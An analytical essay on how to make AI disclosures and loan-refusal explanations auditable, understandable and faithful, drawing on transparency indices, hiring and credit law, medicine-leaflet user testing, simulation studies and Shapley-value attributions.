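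Buyers can compare suppliers more easily with a score than with a list. The best-known example scores developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

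Each indicator has a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. An auditor needs the notes and the example most. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could respond before publication, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

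The final average was 41, so it was about 31 before the companies responded. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The actual agreement was much higher. This suggests that separate auditors could apply these indicators and usually reach the same result, which nobody could expect if the standard were "appropriately understandable".

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The total conceals a lot, though. OpenAI and DeepSeek finished three points apart with very different disclosures:

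| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 35 | 32 |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Computing power | 0% | 44% |
| Safeguards added in training | 80% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

The two companies received the same mark on only 53 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned 25 points that DeepSeek didn't, and DeepSeek earned 22 that OpenAI didn't. In the loan case, an auditor has to know which version of the language model read the credit file, so the indicator on whether a developer discloses how it numbers and retires its versions would be more useful than the total. Six of the 13 developers, including DeepSeek, didn't earn that point.

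Scores from different years also need careful comparison, because the test itself can change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year, and Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated. However, they kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same and made several stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, which may have lowered scores. The 17-point figure doesn't separate these effects from those of companies disclosing less, though some did. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

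The indicators became stricter partly because companies had been earning points for disclosures that nobody could use. An earlier indicator accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a developer could get credit for stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". The new version requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Probably the best reply to the objection that companies can meet items in form only is to write down what counts, give an example, and tighten the wording when people find a way round it.

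A company can still earn a point without disclosing the information if it states that it lacks it and names whoever has it. Writer, which sells models to businesses, scored 100% on usage data, although it disclosed that it lacks key information about how its customers use its models. The rule is defensible because readers learn whom to ask next, but a perfect score for usage data doesn't mean outsiders can find out how people use the model.

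### Complete disclosures that mislead

A disclosure can include every item and still be false. The bank could fill in "data used: the applicant's own credit file" for every loan, including the one where the agent retrieved a stranger's file. A checklist would show the item as present. The IEEE levels and the index might not reveal the error either, because the levels grade the functions that users get and the index scores what companies disclose.

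The remedy is to name, beside each item, the evidence that could prove it wrong. For the credit file, this would be the log of retrievals and the credit agency's own record of requests. The auditor then compares a random sample of disclosure letters with that evidence. If 60 sampled letters contain no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the letters contain errors.

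A pilot at Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows what such a comparison can reveal. Contractors use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained and Nonalgorithmic describes, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved. The government knew this because it had recorded both the AI's decisions and the clinicians', and nobody could have learned it from a label describing the tool as validated.

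A company can also mislead without lying by supplying too much information. The software company could deliver 400 pages and mention on page 312 that the agent finds credit files by name and date of birth, which would explain how it picked up a stranger's file. The bank's staff would probably miss this even though it was disclosed. Adding items to the list makes such details easier to miss, so a longer list isn't always better.

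A stated purpose gives the writer a reason to leave things out. If the bank needs the document to decide which proposals a clerk should double-check, the matching method belongs on the first page and the model's energy use can go in an annex. An auditor can test the document by giving a clerk five minutes to find out from it how the agent identifies applicants. Understandability concerns whether the clerk then grasps what she has found.

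The objection about volume has limits, because a long annex that clerks never open may be what an investigator needs after something has gone wrong. The usual solution is a short document for one audience and a long one for another, where the short one includes a reference to the long one.

### New York's hiring law

An exact duty may also go unmet. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is among the most exact disclosure laws. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

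The summary has to include impact ratios. An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to disclose the ratios but doesn't set a minimum. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether an employer has posted the figures.

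In their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices (just over 3%).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posted nothing may have used no such tool, decided that its tool fell outside the law, or ignored the law. An outsider can't tell which, so the researchers call the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.

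The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 is stronger evidence of violations. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Even if half of these turned out to be lawful, the department would have missed most of the violations. The department relied heavily on complaints, and candidates who never receive a notice have little reason to complain.

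Employers also have a motive not to publish, because a low impact ratio could give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim, while the fines for not publishing start at a few hundred dollars. A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to publish a statement, even if it uses no such tool. A missing statement would then itself be a violation, and an inspector could disprove a false one.

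### A disclosure sheet for the loan

The sheet below applies these lessons to the refused loan. Each row lists a piece of information, its intended reader, its purpose and the evidence that could show the entry to be false. The bank would send the applicant the rows meant for her with the refusal letter and keep the rest ready for the clerk, the auditor and the regulator.

| Information | Entry | Reader and purpose | Evidence that could disprove it |
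|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | An agent proposed the refusal; a clerk signed it | Applicant, to decide whether to ask for a new review | Log entries for the proposal and the signature |
| Facts used | Each debt and income figure passed to the scoring tool, with its source | Applicant, to find errors | The logged list of facts |
| Files retrieved | Two; one belonged to somebody else | Applicant, to contest the decision; auditor, to find out why it happened | The credit agency's record of requests |
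| Result | Score 41; cut-off 50 | Applicant, to see how far short she fell; auditor, to check the lending policy | A rerun of the stored scoring tool; the policy in force that day |
| Versions | Agent, language model and scoring tool; the tool changed a week earlier | Auditor, to reconstruct the system | Technical documentation and the bank's approval of the update |
| Intended purpose | Consumer loans of up to €50,000 to residents of one country | Bank, to decide where it may use the agent | The software company's instructions; a sample of logged loans |
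| Known limitation | The agent matches files by name and date of birth | Clerk, to decide what to double-check | Tests with applicants who share both |
| Payment | A flat fee per application, whatever the result | Regulator, to look for conflicts of interest | The contract |
| Refusal rates | Rates by sex and origin for the past year | Regulator, to look for discrimination | Rates recalculated from a sample drawn from the letters |

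The applicant would learn the most from the second and third rows. She would immediately notice a debt she never took on, even if the bank had missed the second file. The second row could therefore reveal a mistake the bank made in the third.

The third row also creates a problem, because the file belongs to a real person. The bank can tell the applicant that it retrieved somebody else's file, but it has to withhold that person's name and any other identifying details. If the stranger's debts are on the list, the second row can't be complete. The bank could give the amounts, mark them as coming from the wrong file and leave out the lenders' names. The auditor would need to see the full entries to confirm that the bank withheld only what privacy required.

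Lenders often object that applicants will game a cut-off if it is disclosed. This is a fair objection to publishing the whole formula, since people could then adjust whichever figures are easiest to change. It is a much weaker objection to telling one applicant her score after a refusal. Knowing that she was nine points short won't lower her debts, though she might sensibly ask for a smaller loan. If the bank still prefers to withhold the cut-off, it should enter "withheld" and the reason, so that the auditor can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

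## What "understandable" can be taken to require

The applicant could receive every row of the disclosure sheet meant for her and still not know what to do with it. If she takes "score 41; cut-off 50" to mean 41 points out of 50, she may think she did well. Because understandability depends on what a specified reader can do with the information, an auditor can test it by giving such readers a task and counting how many succeed.

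The documents in the loan case have at least three readers. An outside expert has to work out from them how the agent operates. The applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal, and on what grounds. The clerk has to notice a wrong proposal and stop it. A version history that is essential to the expert would only distract the applicant.

### A reviewer who has never seen the system

Financial auditors also have to keep understandable records, and International Standard on Auditing 230 requires that a particular kind of reader be able to understand them. In the British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), that reader is "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit". This person must be able to understand from the file which procedures the auditors performed, what evidence and results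 they obtained, and how they reached their conclusions on significant matters.

The standard also defines an "experienced" reader as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the applicable standards and law, the client's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. The file therefore doesn't have to explain basic accounting, but it can't rely on anything that only the original team remembers. Under a note in the standard, auditors may clarify the file orally, but oral explanations alone are not adequate support for their work.

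The test is easy to apply to the loan agent. The auditor finds someone who knows credit models but had no part in this one, hands over the documentation and forbids calls to the developers. The reviewer then answers questions whose answers the auditor already knows, such as which version of the scoring tool was running on a given day, what the agent does when it finds two credit files, and which loans it is unsuitable for. If the reviewer gets one wrong, the documentation fails on that point. ISA 230 doesn't prescribe this exercise or set a pass mark, so whoever inspects an audit file is in effect the only reviewer. Three reviewers would be better, because any question they disagreed on would show the auditor where the documentation was ambiguous.

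American bank regulators once had a similar test. In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 2011) and the Federal Reserve advised banks to document their models in enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model" could understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The guidance specified a reader and three things to understand, but it defined the reader much more vaguely than ISA 230 does. A statistician from another department and a member of the bank's board may both be unfamiliar with a model, and a document that is clear to the statistician could easily confuse the board member.

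The regulators dropped this test on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its version of the 2011 text, known as SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same change for the banks it supervises. The new two-sentence passage on documentation describes adequate documentation as helpful for managing models and for continuity, but it doesn't mention anyone who has to understand it. Regulators will not criticize banks solely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

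The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". An American bank with the same loan agent could apply the guidance to the scoring tool, if that is an ordinary statistical model, but not to the agent as a whole. According to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July note from the consultancy CRA, the regulators planned to request information on both kinds of AI. Meanwhile, a bank can keep the 2011 sentence in its own policy, though it would help to specify who the unfamiliar party is.

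### The applicant, and a €10 phone contract

The most detailed legal account of what a person must be able to understand about an automated refusal is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

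An Austrian court found that CK could not work out from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company sent nothing more. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce the ruling, then asked the Court of Justice what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". The enforcing court's expert had suggested that the company disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have had to list scores it calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check the result.

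The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that CK needed to understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively exercise her GDPR rights to express her view on it and contest it. She was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

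A small example shows the trouble with formulas. Suppose the bank's scoring tool uses this one, with amounts in thousands of euros:

score = 68.5 + 0.5 × income − 1.7 × debts

The bank has recorded an income of €30,000 and debts of €25,000, of which €10,000 belong to the stranger. The applicant's score is 68.5 + 15 − 42.5, or 41. To find out what would have brought her to 50, she has to see that she was nine points short, divide 9 by 1.7 and work out that she needed about €5,300 less debt. Many applicants wouldn't manage this, and a real model can have hundreds of terms.

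The bank could instead write, "We would have approved the loan if your debts had been €19,700 or less." The applicant knows that she owes €15,000, so she can see that an error changed the result. The court held that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

An expert could still use the formula to check the bank's arithmetic, which the single sentence doesn't allow. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

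The judges also compared the word "meaningful" across languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the regulation use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The court treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation has to be both clear and useful. For example, "Your score was too low" is clear, but it doesn't tell the applicant enough to contest the decision.

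Article 86 of the EU AI Act uses similar words for a somewhat different right.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as the court reads it | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, even if a person decides |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
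| Quality of the explanation | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible | "Clear and meaningful" |
| What the person must be able to do with it | Express a view and contest the decision | Nothing in the article; Recital 171 mentions exercising their rights |

Given that recital, a court would probably read "meaningful" in much the same way in both laws. The difference in the first row matters more to the applicant. Because a clerk signed her refusal, the bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the GDPR right doesn't apply. She could reply with the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, under which a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Her argument is good if the clerk signs nearly everything the agent proposes. Article 86 avoids this dispute, but it probably has no practical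 effect on private lenders yet.

Neither law sets a minimum score for intelligibility. In a dispute, a judge would read the bank's letter and decide whether it was intelligible, but judges have far more practice with difficult documents than most loan applicants.

### The clerk who has to catch the mistake

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for employers, most of which also apply to banks. What does the overseer see that might counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily? Can the overseer correct an output in any case, or only in predefined exceptional ones? How does the system log an override?

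A clerk can override a proposal if she has a button and the authority to press it. Noticing that the proposal is wrong is harder, because she needs something to compare it with. Suppose her screen shows the score, the proposed refusal and a fluent paragraph about €25,000 of debt. These are consistent because they all come from the same two files, and a better-written paragraph would only make them more convincing. If the screen also shows the €15,000 the applicant declared on her form, the clerk can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about language models.

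*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends conditions beyond the screen's design: overseers should know they may override the system, train on cases known to be wrong, and suffer no career penalty for overriding where the employer measures throughput. The system's confidence, the main drivers of its output and its limits should be available when they decide. The paper cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The Kentucky result suggests that a bank should repeat any test of its clerks, because their behaviour in the first month may not last.

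For such a test, the auditor could mix 20 proposals known to be wrong into a batch of 200 and hold back the letters. Suppose two clerks each override 20 proposals:

| | Wrong proposals stopped, of 20 | Correct proposals overturned, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| First clerk | 16 (80%) | 4 (2%) |
| Second clerk | 2 (10%) | 18 (10%) |

The second clerk did no better than someone choosing at random, yet both clerks have an override rate of 10%, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart from a log of overrides alone. Both would probably do worse in ordinary work than on the test, because people look harder when they suspect planted errors, and because real errors may be much rarer than one in ten.

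### Medicine leaflets and sixteen people out of twenty

Regulators of medicines have tested whether the public can understand a document for about two decades. Under EU law, the leaflet in a medicine pack must reflect consultations with patients to ensure that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The European Commission's readability guideline of January 2009, which Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025) has republished, describes one acceptable method:

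1. The company decides beforehand which information matters most, such as the dose and the serious side effects.
2. It recruits people who could imagine needing the medicine, including some who find written information difficult. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part.
3. An interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions aloud, in different words and a different order from the leaflet. Participants find the passage and answer in their own words.
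4. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well, and then tests ten more.

The leaflet passes if, on every question, at least 16 of the 20 participants can find the information, answer correctly and act appropriately. The threshold comes from requiring 90% of participants to find the information and 90% of those to understand it, which is 81% overall, or about 16 of 20. Companies can't average the results across questions, so a good score on storage doesn't make up for a bad one on overdoses.

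Whether a user test measures understanding depends largely on its questions. The British medicines regulator's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* (MHRA, 2019) rejects requests to point to a section or list four side effects, because people can do both without understanding anything. A suitable question describes a situation, such as noticing unusual aches in your legs after starting the tablets, and asks what you would do. The regulator counts an answer that a participant found only "with difficulty" as a failure, and it considers written questionnaires alone unlikely to be enough.

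*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) also applied the method to the explanation of a decision. It tested a summary of how the European Medicines Agency had decided to approve a medicine, with 40 members of the public in four rounds of ten. A refusal letter is a similar kind of text, though shorter and more personal.

The pass mark leaves wide uncertainty about the true share of patients who can answer a question, because 20 people is a small sample. If that share is p, the result in a sample of 20 has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/20), and a 95% confidence interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 80%. The standard error is 11.0 points at p = 58.4% and 6.1 points at p = 91.9%, which puts both values 1.96 standard errors from 80%. A result of 16 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, and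 at the lower end about four patients in ten couldn't use the information.

Requiring every question to pass makes up for some of this. The last column below assumes twelve equally difficult questions and, for simplicity, that their results are independent.

| True share who succeed | Chance of passing one question | Chance of passing all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Almost none |
| 70% | 24% | Almost none |
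| 80% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 96% | 59% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 97% |

The method will almost certainly fail a leaflet that is mediocre throughout, but it is much worse at catching a leaflet that is excellent except for one vital warning. If only 70% of patients understand the warning, the leaflet will still pass on that question about one time in four.

The test has two further weaknesses. First, the company keeps testing until ten people do well, so the first ten count only because their results were good. The last ten are the fairer sample, but eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Second, the 16 people who succeed can be different for each question, so a leaflet can pass even if nobody understood all of it. With twelve questions and four failures on each, the 48 failures could be spread so that all 20 people missed at least two questions.

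Testing hasn't made leaflets easy to read. A later Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, concluded that the leaflets' language was often too complex and that older people and those with poor literacy were at a particular disadvantage. A bank that copies the method should examine its weakest readers' results separately.

### Predicting what the model will do

Computer scientists more often measure understanding with simulation tests, in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. The applicant attempts a counterfactual simulation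 when she asks whether she would have got the loan without one of the debts.

In either kind, the correct prediction is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) showed people explanations from programs that identify birds in pictures. A participant who correctly named the bird still failed the simulation test if the program had mistaken it for another species. This matters for loans because an experienced clerk may know which applicants deserve credit but not what the agent will propose.

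There is surprisingly little evidence that explanations help people with this. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no general knowledge questions with GPT-4's answers. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The test used 50 questions, altered in seven ways.

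| How the question changed | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| A related word in place of the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Rewritten by a language model (three sets) | 46% to 58% | 47% to 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With 100 predictions of each type, the overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, so the true gain could be zero. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that rise may come from seeing the same questions again, but the volunteers clearly felt that they understood GPT-4 much better, even though their predictions had hardly improved. GPT-4 is now several generations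 old, and the questions were trivia, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or to loan decisions. Still, the gap between how much the volunteers' confidence rose and how little their predictions improved is a good reason not to let a bank prove that its letters are understandable by asking customers whether they found them clear.

The last type of question in the table resembles the applicant's because it changes one of the facts behind the answer. Even with an explanation, volunteers did worse on it than a coin toss would have. According to Hong and Roth, the explanation often didn't cover the condition that had changed. People did best when the explanation included a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. This favours a letter that states a threshold, such as the €19,700, over one that describes the applicant's finances in general terms.

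Predicting a model's output is also a different skill from catching its errors, so a bank that wants its clerks to catch errors should test them on that. In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Hong and Roth's volunteers didn't have to correct GPT-4, so their results can't show whether plain-language explanations avoid this problem.

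Because human volunteers are slow and expensive, some researchers now give the test to language models instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these stand-ins often barely need the explanation. The stand-ins had to predict how another model had classified a text, and the researchers chose the texts so that this model was wrong on half of them. A stand-in that always gave the true category would score 50%. On several datasets the stand-ins scored above 70% without an explanation, so they must have matched at least 40% of the other model's errors.

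When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", they found another shortcut. The best-scoring "explanation" revealed only which category each label stood for, not how the model worked. They recommend including more of the model's errors in such tests and comparing every explanation with one that reveals only what the labels mean.

Hong and Roth's results also suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people. Explanations raised the accuracy of their two language-model judges by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, compared with two points for the volunteers. On the yes-or-no questions that both groups answered, the judges agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. A bank could use a language model to find badly worded test questions, but the model's score would not be evidence that applicants understand the letter.

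### What a readability score misses

A readability formula is cheaper still. The best known is Rudolf Flesch's, from 1948, in which a higher score means an easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"Your score was too low" has five one-syllable words and scores 117. "Removing the car loan would have raised your score above the minimum" has 12 words and 17 syllables and scores 75. The formula gives the higher score to the sentence that is no use to the applicant. It also doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense. "Your debts are too high for your income" and "Your income is too high for your debts" both score 104, because they have the same number of words and syllables.

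A bank required to reach a certain score could do so by cutting long words and splitting sentences, and it might well remove the reasons in the process. The formula is still useful as an early warning. If a letter's sentences average 40 words, the bank should rewrite it before paying anyone to test it.

### A test for the refusal letter

The following test borrows its method from the leaflets and tries to repair their statistics. The bank writes a sample letter with these contents:

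- An AI agent proposed the refusal, and an employee approved it.
- The score was 41, and the bank lends at 50 or above.
- The bank counted an income of €30,000 and three debts: a car loan of €9,000, a credit card balance of €6,000 and a personal loan of €10,000.
- The bank would have approved the loan if the debts had been €19,700 or less.
- The applicant can ask for a new review until a given date, at a given address.

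The bank recruits 200 adults who roughly match its applicants in age, education and first language. Nobody who works in lending can take part, and at least a quarter should be people who find official letters difficult. Each participant plays an applicant whose finances appear on a card. For 100 participants, the card lists all three debts, so the letter is correct. For the other 100, the card leaves out the personal loan, so the letter contains somebody else's debt. The bank needs the first group to distinguish readers who notice a mistake from readers who object to everything.

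An interviewer asks the questions in random order, and participants answer in their own words with the letter and the card in front of them.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How did the bank reach its decision? | A computer program proposed it, and an employee approved it |
| Would you dispute any of the figures? | Faulty letter: the €10,000 loan. Correct letter: none |
| If your debts had come to €15,000, what would the bank have decided? | It would have approved the loan, because €15,000 is below the limit |
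| Would the bank have lent you a smaller amount? | Nobody can tell from this letter |
| If you wanted to object, what would you do, and by when? | Ask for a review at the right address before the deadline |

The fourth question checks whether the letter makes people more confident than they should be, as GPT-4's explanations seem to have done. Before the main test, the bank should try all five questions on 20 other people who get a letter without the explanation. If most of them answer a question correctly anyway, that question measures common sense and needs replacing.

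The pass mark for the question about disputed figures is 87 out of 100 in each group. If only 80% of applicants could answer it, a group would reach 87 less than 5% of the time. The other four questions have the same answer in both groups, so their pass mark is 170 out of 200, which gives the same assurance. A letter that 90% of applicants could use would pass the whole test about three times in four, and one that 95% could use would almost always pass. At least 80 of the 100 people with the faulty letter should also both spot the wrong debt and know how to object, because getting the mistake corrected takes both. If the letter fails, the bank revises it and repeats the test with 200 new people, counting only their results.

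At 15 minutes each, the interviews would take 50 hours, which is reasonable for a letter that thousands of people will receive. The quarter of readers who find official letters difficult are too few to support a firm conclusion about that group. If the bank wants the same assurance about them, it has to recruit another 150, bringing their number to 200.

Unlike leaflets, refusal letters give every applicant different figures and reasons. If the bank fills in a fixed template, it can test the most complex version, perhaps a joint application with eight debts, as the British regulator advises for leaflets that cover several strengths of a medicine. If a language model writes the reasons afresh each time, the bank has no template to test and would have to draw real letters at random, remove the personal details and test a different one on each participant. It would then know how understandable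 its letters usually are, but not whether this applicant could understand hers. None of the 200 readers could tell whether €19,700 was the right figure, because they would see only the letter.

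## Whether an understandable explanation is accurate

Suppose the bank's letter had instead said, "We refused the loan because you changed jobs last year." All 200 readers would have understood it. But the scoring tool uses only income and debts, so the explanation would be false. The comprehension test can't detect this because its answer key comes from the letter.

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the output. To test this, the auditor needs the system or a stored copy of it, but not readers. In the actual letter, the bank wrote that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €19,700 or less. The auditor enters that figure and the applicant's recorded income into the version of the tool that ran that day and gets 50.01, which passes. At €19,800 the score is 49.84, which fails, so the bank's figure is accurate to the nearest €100.

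An explanation can be faithful to a decision based on wrong facts. The tool counted €10,000 of a stranger's debt as hers, and the letter included it, so the letter is faithful. If the bank had left that debt out of the letter but still counted it in the decision, the letter would have listed only her own debts, but it would have been an unfaithful explanation.

American lenders already have to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B, cited in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender would break this rule if it gave a job change as a reason when its model hadn't used that factor. But the interpretation doesn't prescribe one method for selecting the reasons,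 and different methods can select different ones.

### Dividing the blame

Banks whose models have hundreds of inputs often use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. Many of these methods use the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time and measures how much the expected output changes at each step. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order.

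*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a tiny model to show how two versions of this calculation can disagree. Adapted to loans, the model gives 1 (approve) to anyone with a high income and 0 (refuse) to anyone with a low one. Half of all applicants have a high income. The bank also stores each applicant's tax band, which always matches income, but the model does not use it. For an applicant with a low income, the expected output falls from 0.5 to 0, so the calculation has to divide −0.5 between income and tax band.

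The result depends on how the calculation fills in an input it hasn't revealed yet. The conditional version uses values typical of people who share the revealed inputs, so once the calculation reveals a low tax band, it fills in a low income too. The interventional version draws the missing value from all applicants, so the income it fills in still has an even chance of being high.

| Version | Order | Income's share | Tax band's share |
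|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Income first | −0.5 | 0 |
| | Tax band first | 0 | −0.5 |
| | **Average** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |
| Interventional | Income first | −0.5 | 0 |
| | Tax band first | −0.5 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **−0.5** | **0** |

Both results are correctly computed Shapley values, but only the interventional one is faithful to the model, because changing the tax band alone would never change the output. The problem also occurs with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten variables available. The conditional calculation also gave credit to the other seven.

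Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two calculations depends on the purpose. They trained a model on real loans and ranked each applicant's variables by each calculation. They set the variables to their averages one by one, in the order of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because in a model of that type a variable's interventional value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates well what the method measures, but it isn't independent evidence for the method.

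The conditional version can help a regulator who suspects that a model discriminates through stand-ins for a characteristic it doesn't use directly. The regulator still has to settle the list of variables first because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains, adding or leaving out a redundant variable changes the shares of the others. In the example above, a second copy of income would cut income's share from a half to a third, even though the model stayed the same.

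### Compared with whom

An attribution also requires a comparison. The applicant scored 41, nine points below the passing score, and the bank could compare her with either of two hypothetical applicants who barely passed.

| Comparison applicant | Income | Debts | Score | Points she lost through income | Points she lost through debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €30,000 | €19,700 | 50 | 0 | 9 |
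| Second | €48,000 | €25,000 | 50 | 9 | 0 |

The whole reason is her debts in one comparison and her income in the other, so "Your debts were the main reason" is neither true nor false until the bank names the comparison. The interpretation of Regulation B gives two examples of comparisons: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile near the passing score, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. Since both people in the table fit that description, the bank would have to be more specific, for example by using the average of everyone who scored 50 to 52 in the past year.

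Explanations can also mislead when inputs act in combination. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo that names the factors with the largest Shapley shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

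Ranking factors by whether changing each one alone would change the decision doesn't work in every case. If a tool refuses anyone with high debts or a missed payment, an applicant with both would still be refused after correcting either one. The ranking would therefore count neither as a reason for the refusal.

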